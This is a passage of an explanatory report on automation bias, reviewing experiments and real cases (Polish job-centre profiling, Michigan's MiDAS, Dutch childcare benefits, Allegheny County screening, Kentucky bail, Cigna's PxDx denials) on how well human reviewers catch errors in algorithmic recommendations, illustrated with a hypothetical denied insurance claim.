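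Still, the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The researchers counted a case as over-reliance when an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unaided student had judged correctly. This happened across the requirements, but in few cases for each, and the losses were smaller than the gains from following correct advice.

The result is much more encouraging than that of the mammography study, possibly because the students could check each recommendation against a quoted passage, the questions had fairly definite answers, and they had ten minutes, two and a half times what court staff get. Worledge and colleagues designed the citations to prevent over-reliance, and the citations may well explain the result. But they compared the assistant only with no assistant, so they cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the advice.

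Much of the improvement with the assistant came from students rejecting valid paperwork less often. For the most serious defects, unaided students rejected 8 of 11 faulty filings and assisted students rejected 9. Assisted students caught 12 of 19 defects in the debtor's address, while unaided students caught 13. The one large improvement in catching defects was on mismatched amounts, where unaided students caught 11 of 18 and assisted students caught 17. Debtors who never appear in court depend on reviewers catching defects, but the sample contained so few that it provides little evidence on whether the assistant helps reviewers catch them.

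The sample may also be smaller than it sounds. The comparison uses 204 reviews from each group, which together is about half of what 66 people reviewing 12 cases each would produce. The unaided students were also stricter than the real court, perhaps because they had more time and an explicit checklist. The comparison could therefore understate how useful the assistant would be to court staff, who miss more than the students did.

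A common worry about language models is that their fluent, confident wording makes wrong advice harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but says none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. The trial by Worledge and colleagues did not compare fluent advice with plain advice either, but it did show that people with some professional training can catch a language model's mistakes when they can open the evidence with one click.

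### When disagreeing takes more work

In the court trial, a student needed one click to answer either "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Dolan's handler could approve the denial with one click but needed about thirty minutes to override it. Beck and colleagues tested a much milder version of this imbalance with 2,784 participants recruited online in the United States.

The participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The other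 half only had to mark it.

People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more of the AI's errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work did not make people worse at the task overall, though a reader could easily conclude that it did from Beck and colleagues' summary, which emphasises the missed errors.

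Missed errors matter most to someone in Dolan's position. When the software wrongly recommends a denial and the reviewer misses the error, it leads to a refusal letter, and a better record on other people's correct denials does not help her. The experiment imposed a very small burden, since typing a number takes a few seconds. A thirty-minute override would probably discourage corrections far more, but this experiment does not show by how much.

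The kind of error made a bigger difference than the typing. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like misspelled or invented numbers, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of errors that they could recognise only by knowing the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

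Claims handling involves both kinds of check. Anyone can look in the plumber's report to see whether the fitting under Dolan's sink split, but deciding whether a burst in old plumbing that also dripped counts as "sudden" means applying the rules of her policy. This evidence suggests that reviewers will be much better at checking facts than at applying rules, unless the insurer trains them in the policy wording.

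People who disliked AI and automation were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. Beck and colleagues had asked about these attitudes a week earlier, so the questions probably did not influence the task, but they had answers from only 1,230 people, 44% of the sample. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though a larger bonus might have.

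Participants also spent about the same time on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds). In this experiment, a manager monitoring time per file could not have used it to identify which cases needed another look.

### Experts, officials and the case against a general bias

Many of these experiments use students or paid online participants, who lose nothing if they approve a mistake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this may explain much of the automation bias in the literature. They reviewed 37 studies of people working with AI systems and counted nine that found the bias and four that did not.

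Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks that suited their jobs.

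This is a reasonable objection to applying laboratory results directly to claims handlers, but the count is rough. The three groups add up to ten studies, one more than the survey's own total, and the count ignores how large each effect was. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to make predictions, which are hard to check, so it is unclear whether the experts did better because of their expertise or because their tasks were easier to check.

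The mammography study is a counterexample, because the radiologists were experts doing their usual work and wrong advice still misled them badly. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, mentions similar results for chest X-rays, including among experts. Expertise seems to offer some protection, but an insurer cannot assume that being doctors will keep its medical directors from being misled.

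In experiments on public decisions in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human, and the same was true in an experiment with civil servants. These results are evidence against automation bias, if the term means giving advice extra weight because a machine produced it.

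But a reviewer can follow bad software without treating it as special. If Dolan's handler would have accepted a colleague's note saying "gradual seepage" just as readily, her claim still fails. The Dutch experiments compared two sources of advice, so they give us good reason to doubt that people are in awe of algorithms, but weaker reason to think that reviewers catch errors.

The same researchers also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in one experiment with members of the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. They did not find it among civil servants, but they tested them soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful. The result therefore does not show that officials are generally free of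 the problem. Selective adherence may not be visible in an overall accuracy figure, because reviewers can correct errors much more often for one group of claimants than for another while the average stays the same.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried to reduce bias of this kind. They had 48 non-experts make parole decisions unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions with the chart showed less sex and ethnic bias than unaided decisions, but only marginally less than decisions with plain recommendations. The recommendations were balanced by design and the bias shown in the charts was randomly generated, so the charts contained no real information about the advice. The benefit probably came from getting people to think about fairness.

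*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the humans were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and typically worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately.

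This average is a problem for human sign-off because firms usually install software where they think it outperforms their staff, which is where a reviewer is least likely to improve on it. The court trial looks like a mild exception, since students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements. An insurer could not count on the same result without testing its own system.

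### Having reviewers judge first

One remedy is to make the reviewer form a view before seeing the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied what they call cognitive forcing functions, small obstacles that interrupt a quick decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) gives as examples showing the AI's suggestion after a delay and making people ask for it. It reports that such designs led people to adopt AI suggestions more critically.

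Ziadeh and Knoche similarly conclude from their survey that people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a hypothesis, while those who formed one first used the AI more appropriately and decided more accurately. This supports the blind assessment that Mello and colleagues want for complex medical requests.

The drawback is that a handler who decides a case alone and then compares his answer with the software's has done all the work the software was supposed to save. An insurer could limit this work by using the method only for proposed denials, or for a random sample of them. The handler would also have to start from the original documents. If he forms his first impression from an AI-made summary that leaves out the split fitting, he will reach the same wrong answer without ever seeing the recommendation.

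Recchia and colleagues tried a variation on this idea with 192 people, who answered hard questions with help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that got 75% of them right. Participants knew the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong but had no overall advantage.

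That trade-off could still be worthwhile for denials. An insurer might require the software to present the best case for paying before the case for refusing. In Dolan's claim, software required to present that case first might have searched for evidence of a burst and found it on the first page of the plumber's report.

Telling reviewers to investigate further is less promising. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who already believes an answer can easily find material that seems to support it. A handler who expects seepage could likewise spend ten minutes looking at old brown stains and become more certain of it.

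### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch errors. Lumbroso describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with language models. An explanation gives the reviewer a reason to agree, and that reason can sound sensible even when the recommendation is wrong.

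Whether an explanation helps people make better decisions depends on its form. Chen and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from displays that show how much each factor contributed to a prediction, because they give the reader nothing to check. Explanations that used examples improved decisions. Kim and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency in the explanation.

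The Default Assistant follows this approach. An insurer that copied it would put the plumber's sentence about the split fitting next to the proposed category, with a link to the page. This works only if the software finds the right sentence. If the screen cited only the brown staining, even accurately, Dolan's handler could check the source and it would confirm the wrong answer. For proposed denials, the software would also need to search for evidence against its recommendation.

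Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence for them is weak. A general warning does not identify which of the day's seventy files contains the error. In the chest X-ray research mentioned in the guide for sonographers, clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Tao and colleagues showed every student in their experiment a note saying that AI content can include mistakes, but students who had nothing else to slow them down still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions.

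Training works somewhat better, but only for one type of error. In a separate aviation study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. Afterwards, participants made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. A likely reason is that people can learn to question a recommendation on the screen, but have nothing to question when the software doesn't show one. The missing field on Dolan's form is a problem of omission.

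In the same study, two-person teams were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to flag, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Insurers often add a second signature as a safeguard, but this result suggests that it adds little protection when both people look at the same screen. A second reviewer would probably help more by working from the original documents without knowing what the first had decided.

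### Making reviewers give reasons

Tao and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that requiring reviewers to give reasons can help them catch errors. Students in a university data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately bad: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one drew an invalid conclusion, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a brief reason each time.

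Requiring students to give reasons made them more selective without making them more suspicious of suggestions in general. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Beck and colleagues found instead that extra work led people to correct fewer errors, but their participants had to do more only if they disagreed with the AI. Tao's students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion. An insurer that demands a written reason only for overrides, as Dolan's does, is following Beck's setup rather than Tao's. It should ask for at least as much justification when a handler approves a denial.

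The written reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote vague approval such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's own arguments. A few rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary". Ten of the 64 students in this group still accepted all eight suggestions. The requirement may therefore have worked mostly by slowing people down. Students who did not accept everything typically took about five minutes to decide when they had to give reasons, and two minutes when they did not.

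Students who gave reasons still made many mistakes, rejecting only 59% of flawed suggestions and 14% of sound ones. If wrong rejections and wrong acceptances count equally, their review produces fewer mistakes than accepting everything only when more than about 19% of suggestions are flawed. For students who gave no reasons, the threshold is about 35%. The calculation is a little unfair to the students, since a writer can have good grounds for ignoring a sound suggestion. But the general point matters for insurers, because when software is right 95% of the time, reviewers reduce the total number of mistakes only if they rarely reject its sound recommendations.

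A related idea is to tell reviewers that they will have to answer for their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that social accountability reduced automation bias in earlier research. However, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect on performance when they made some professional pilots more accountable than others during simulated flights in highly automated cockpits.

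However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign this feeling at random, so the study cannot show whether feeling responsible makes people careful or careful people tend to feel responsible. It therefore gives little support to the idea that putting a handler's name on a letter will make them read the file.

Mosier and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to remember seeing expected signals that were not there. When someone investigates a denial months later, a handler who says he saw nothing in the file about a burst pipe, or that he remembers reading about a slow leak, may likewise be sincere but wrong. A record of which documents he opened would be better evidence than his memory.

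### Planting errors in the queue

An insurer could also slip known mistakes into a reviewer's queue to keep him alert and to measure how many he catches. Beck and colleagues came close to testing whether such mistakes keep people alert. They gave half of their participants three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half three correct ones. The two groups performed about the same on the next seven tables, so encountering errors alone did not make people more careful.

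Planting errors might work better if the insurer told the handler afterwards which one he had missed and showed him the page that would have revealed it. None of the experiments described here tested this, so an insurer that tried it should compare handlers who get the feedback with handlers who don't.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. They show what share of wrong denials handlers reverse during ordinary work, whereas a trial with old water claims would show this only in an announced test. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because Beck's participants caught most wrong digits but few errors that depended on rules. The insurer would also have to make sure that no planted denial reached a customer.

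### What an afternoon cannot show

The biggest difference between these experiments and an office is how often errors occur. Half of the suggestions in the writing experiment were flawed, four of the seven scored tables had a wrong figure, and 12 of the 40 later mammogram suggestions were wrong. Suppose an insurer's software is wrong on 2% of files. A handler with seventy files a day would typically see one or two errors a day, and some days none. After weeks of this, checking would seem like a waste of time. Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that such handlers do worse than people who expect an error every few minutes, though none of these experiments tested this.

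Time pressure also differs between the experiment and real work. The law students had ten minutes per case and no backlog. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* mentions research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased reliance on software. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only four minutes per case could change the results in either direction. Unaided reviewers might miss many more defects, which would make the assistant more valuable, or both groups might use the whole time limit, so the assistant would no longer save time.

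Some features of these experiments exaggerate how often reviewers miss the machine's errors. Online participants paid per task have a good reason to hurry, and a radiologist may take a fake product less seriously than a real patient. Experiments can also make reviewers look more careful than they are at work, because people who know that researchers are watching probably read more closely, and no participant has a supervisor who questions overrides.

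Experimenters also need an answer key, so they tend to leave out the disputes that customers care about most. Even in the court trial, the assistants who prepared the key agreed on only 88% of cases for the requirement that was hardest to label. Insurers and customers often disagree about what a policy means or whether a treatment is medically necessary. In such cases, they also disagree about whether a reviewer who overrides the machine has corrected an error or made one.

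None of these trials lasted long enough for habits to form. The court study took four hours, including training. Worledge and colleagues say that people who use the assistant for weeks or months may come to rely on it too much or too little, but may also get better at judging its strengths and weaknesses. They are planning a year-long study at the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff still open the cited pages after many cases.

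## Studies of officials who decide with algorithmic advice

Public agencies have used algorithmic advice long enough for researchers to study how reviewers act after months or years of working with it, in cases where a wrong decision deprives someone of money, help or liberty. But real cases don't come with known correct answers, so researchers need another way to find out which advice was wrong.

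Researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control, such as a software fault or a new law, changes the advice in some cases but not in similar ones. Without such an event, they have to rely on audits and reviews of old files, which are harder to interpret.

### Poland's job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, software calculated each person's category from 24 pieces of information. Clerks recorded some, such as age, gender and disability, at registration and the rest in an interview. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list of options, which included 22 possible obstacles to finding work.

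HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The first category was for people who needed little help, and the second received most of the money. People in the third often had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction. In theory they could apply for some support, but local offices had little to offer them.

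Clerks saw the calculated category and could accept or reject it. Early statistics suggest that they rejected just under 1 in 100. According to AlgorithmWatch, this was mainly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

This 99% agreement rate probably didn't come from confidence in the software. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. These figures reflect the views of offices rather than individual clerks, and an office might find a category useless even when it was correct.

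The override rate also understated the clerks' influence. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. Clerks chose which listed answer best matched what the person had said, so they could probably change the category by choosing a different answer. The result would then count as agreement in the statistics.

*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, identifies policy, organisation, professional role and technology as influences on clerks' oversight, whereas research on automation bias tends to look for the cause of low override rates in the reviewer's mind. The Polish policy was contradictory because the labour ministry called the software advisory but also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, policymakers also promoted the software as objective,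 in contrast to the subjective judgment of officials. Overriding it therefore required clerks to use the judgment that the reform was meant to restrain.

The main known errors were in the scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The rules scored women differently from men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third category. A clerk who saw one person at a time could do little about this. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) also found discrepancies between the algorithm and the law it was supposed to apply, and traced many of them to the ministry and the employment service.

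The clerks' power to override the computer's decisions did little to protect unemployed people, who had no right to challenge those decisions or learn how the system worked. The digital rights group Panoptykon obtained the interview questions and scoring rules only after freedom-of-information requests and a court case. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on a separate ground, that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it used. The government withdrew the system in 2019 as a result.

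### Fraud checks in Michigan and the Netherlands

In Michigan, a system called MiDAS looked for mismatches in the records of people who claimed unemployment benefits and could issue fraud findings against them without any human involvement. Those accused had to repay the money with heavy penalties. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 with some human involvement.

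The error rate was about half as high when an employee was involved, but employees may not have caused the difference. The cases were not randomly assigned, and those that reached an employee may have differed from the start, for example because the claimant had replied with evidence. "Some human involvement" could also mean many things, and the two percentages do not show how often employees rejected an accusation. Even if employees did reduce errors, about 9,900 wrong findings went out after an employee had been involved. Michigan stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

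The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the employee who checked a high-scoring application received no information about why the model had flagged it.

An unexplained flag may be worse than no flag, because the employee has to search the whole file for an unnamed problem and may take a missing signature as confirmation. The authority often demanded that families repay a full year's benefit over small mistakes. That harsh policy caused much of the harm and would have done so without an algorithm. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state was still compensating parents years later. To measure the flag's own influence, researchers would need to know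 how often staff cleared flagged families and how they treated similar families without a flag.

### A glitch in child-welfare screening

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also gave its staff a score without an explanation, but the staff relied on it less. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 based on government records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the screen marked the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

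For part of this period, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers saw the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw up to December 2017 with the ones the model should have produced. This comparison can identify faulty advice even though nobody knows for certain which families needed an investigation.

Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, so they overrode about a third of the flags even though doing so required extra approval. They sent 57% of the cases that were flagged only because of the fault. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Families who should have been flagged remained about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was more than 12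 points too low.

The later investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated families in the same range of scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others.

The hotline workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. Ruth Dolan's handler could open the plumber's report too, but he had six minutes and his screen directed him to other information. The study does not show whether workers hired after the software arrived would do as well.

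The workers may not have noticed that the scores were faulty. A worker who reads the family's real history and gives the score little weight will make decisions that fit the correct score better than the faulty one, because the correct score is based on the same history. The family benefits either way, but the result is better evidence for keeping an independent source of information than for a human ability to spot bad scores.

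The workers gave the score some weight. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, but among calls that the model would have flagged, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

American sentencing guidelines provide a similar natural experiment, because officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl which found that these errors changed the sentences judges imposed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that judges in Maryland were more likely to follow mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences and tended to discount those that were too high.

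### How a recommendation can protect a judge

Albright's own study, on bail in Kentucky, separates predictions from recommendations, which software usually delivers together. A prediction is an estimate of how likely an event is, while a recommendation is a proposal for what to do about it, based on a threshold someone has chosen. Kentucky's judges had predictions first and received recommendations later, so Albright could study what the recommendations added.

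After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, employees used one checklist, mostly about criminal history, to estimate the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The checklist gave a score of up to 24 points, but the judge could hear only the risk level: low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

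In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously been that lenient in only 32%. The law did not change how the points worked. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a short reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the personal consequences of a mistake for judges. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the legislature recommended release. Information alone would not explain an effect of this law, since judges could already hear the risk level.

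In a simplified version of Albright's model, p is the chance that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, and M is the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens. The chance that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail is q, and D is the cost to the judge of keeping someone there. The judge releases the defendant without money bail if

p × M < q × D

Suppose that p is 20%, M is 10, q is 50% and D is 3. Release has an expected cost of 2 and money bail 1.5, so the judge demands money. If the recommendation reduces M to 7, release costs only 1.4, and the judge lets the defendant go. The judge has learned nothing new about the defendant. (The numbers are invented.)

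Albright tested these theories on about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. Decisions for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, barely changed.

However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. A "low" label raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

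Albright estimates the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. Their scores are almost the same, but after June 2011 only those with 13 points or fewer had a recommendation for lenient bail. The gap in lenient decisions at this line was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. Labels and differences in criminal record account for part of the gap in both periods, so Albright subtracts the earlier figure from the later one and gets 6.2 percentage points. Allowing for judges who had not previously used the risk levels gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a 30–40% increase on the 16% rate of lenient decisions for defendants just over the line.

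Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors. A judge has little need for an algorithm to see that they are low risk, but the share of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. The evidence that judges were protecting themselves is weaker. They may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because they didn't want to explain overriding it. Either motive would produce much the same pattern. Albright's direct support for the blame theory is anecdotal and includes reports of New York judges who said in court that the law forced them to release people. The data also cover less than three months before the law, which makes the earlier estimates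 imprecise.

Elections provide some further support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct changed little. Ignoring the advice had become riskier for the judges, although the advice was no more accurate than before. This does not settle the question either, because judges might also become stricter before elections without an algorithm.

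If the blame theory is right, following a recommendation helps protect an official from blame, whatever the recommendation is. Kentucky's favoured leniency. The recommendation to Dolan's handler was to refuse her claim, so refusing was easy to defend, while paying would have exposed him if a supervisor later disagreed. This is compatible with Elish's argument that operators get the blame when automation fails. The decision depends on which choice the handler expects to have to defend, and the Polish clerks apparently expected that to be an override.

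Defendants did not benefit equally from the new leniency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises an earlier paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky's judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in incarceration.

A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This need not contradict Albright, who measured bail decisions rather than time in jail, because some of the people released without money bail would presumably have paid it and been released anyway.

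### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

Albright's study does not show whether judges were right to override the recommendation. That is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed a statistical method for this problem and applied it to bail decisions in one US city.

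In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. These judges look much like the hypothetical Reviewer B, who reversed recommendations without opening a file. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The child-welfare and bail studies measured different things, so their results need not conflict. The hotline workers were more likely to depart from a score when a fault had corrupted it, but nobody tested whether their many departures from correct scores helped children. The bail study compared judges with an algorithm that had no such fault. People could well be useful when a system malfunctions and still make decisions worse by overriding it when it works normally.

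The bail result, like much of Green's evidence, concerns predictions, so it may have little bearing on a checkable fact such as Dolan's split fitting. Deciding how long a patient will need nursing care is closer to the judge's task, so an insurer should be less confident that its reviewers' overrides are improvements in those cases.

An insurer that tested its reviewers only as a group might overlook a skilled minority like this 10%, conclude that overrides were worthless, and discourage everyone from making them. It would do better to measure each reviewer separately and send the hardest files to the best reviewers, although it would need many decisions from each person to tell skill from luck.

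### What an override rate leaves out

The table compares the six systems. The Kentucky figure is a rough calculation from Albright's results. If lenient decisions rose from 31% to about 46%, judges still rejected more than half of the recommendations.

| System | Decision | Advice that staff received | Share overridden | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Which help an unemployed person can apply for | One of three categories | Just under 1% | Audit of the scoring rules |
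| Michigan | Whether a claimant committed fraud | Suspected fraud | Unknown | The agency's review of old findings |
| Netherlands | Whether a family is entitled to childcare benefit | A flag with no reason | Unknown | Outside investigations |
| Allegheny County | Whether to investigate a family | A score, with a "mandatory" label at high risk | About 34% of flagged cases | Recalculated scores |
| Kentucky | Whether to require money bail | A risk level and a recommendation for leniency | More than half | The study measured influence, not errors |
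| One US city | Whether to release a defendant | A recommendation to release or detain | Varied by judge | Estimates of misconduct after release |

Override rates alone don't show how much a recommendation influences officials. Kentucky's judges had a high override rate, yet the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about half. They overrode it often because the legislature had asked for far more leniency than they were used to giving. Officials will rarely override a recommendation that matches what they already do, even if it has no influence on them, so the Polish clerks' low override rate does not by itself show that the software controlled their decisions.

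To measure the influence of advice, a researcher has to know what officials would have decided without it. Poland's statistics cannot show this, because nobody separately recorded the clerks' own choice of category. Natural experiments provide an estimate, but only for the cases that the event affected. Albright's most careful figures are for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, and might not hold for someone with a much longer record.

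Insurers often create natural experiments when they change their software. Suppose Dolan's insurer preselects "gradual seepage" whenever the score reaches 85%, then lowers the threshold to 80%. Claims like hers, at 83%, would now arrive with the box already filled in and a denial letter attached. If refusals rose for claims scoring between 80% and 85% but stayed the same for those just below 80%, the preselected box would be the likely reason. The insurer would need records of what each handler saw on the screen, and someone would have to reread the original documents to find out how many of the extra refusals were wrong.

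## Health insurers in court records and investigations

Insurers rarely publish what their reviewers saw on screen or how long they looked, but a lawsuit can force them to hand over those records. Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that software made the decisions to deny coverage. Neither case has reached trial.

Court filings differ in what they establish. A complaint contains only the patients' allegations, and in its answer the insurer admits some of them and denies others. If the insurer asks for an early dismissal, the judge mostly assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would break the law. A ruling for the patients at that stage lets their case continue but doesn't establish what happened.

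### How PxDx sorts claims

A doctor who bills an insurer enters one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's coverage policies specify which diagnoses justify certain tests and treatments, and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process checks whether the codes on a claim match under those policies. Cigna can pay quickly if they match, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who decides for the insurer whether care is medically necessary.

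Suppose a policy covers an ultrasound for a suspected cyst but not as part of a routine check-up. A claim coded for a cyst is approved, while one coded for a check-up goes to the medical director as a possible denial.

The software in Ruth Dolan's claim compared her file with old ones, whereas PxDx, as Cigna describes it, applies a written rule. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Most programmers would call such a rule an algorithm, but the label matters little because the dispute is about what the medical directors do after the rule flags a claim.

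In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and can approve the denial if they agree that the care was unnecessary. The patients say in the same report that doctors rubber-stamped denials in batches without evaluating each claim. Their complaint alleges that a batch could contain hundreds or thousands of claims and that the doctors never opened patients' files. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Cigna's list of what its doctors review does not mention medical records.

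Cigna also admitted that it has used PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". Cigna treats the medical director's approval as part of the PxDx process, so it did not concede that software made the decision.

A reasonable argument for not opening the patient's file is that it may add nothing when a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the doctor has billed for a different one. Cigna says its policies draw on peer-reviewed research, which lets medical directors work efficiently.

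The weakness of this argument is that the code may be wrong or incomplete. If a clinic enters the check-up code for a patient who came in with pain, the claim looks like a mismatch, and only the clinic or the medical record can show otherwise. A medical director who looks only at the codes will not see the error, just as Dolan's handler found nothing false on her form.

Cigna replies that medical directors can and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the patient needed the care. Under that process, the patient or the clinic has to find the mistake.

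### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

The lawsuit followed a March 2023 article by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

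300,000 denials × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One person working full time could do that in two and a half weeks. At six minutes per file, the time Dolan's handler had, the same denials would have taken 30,000 hours.

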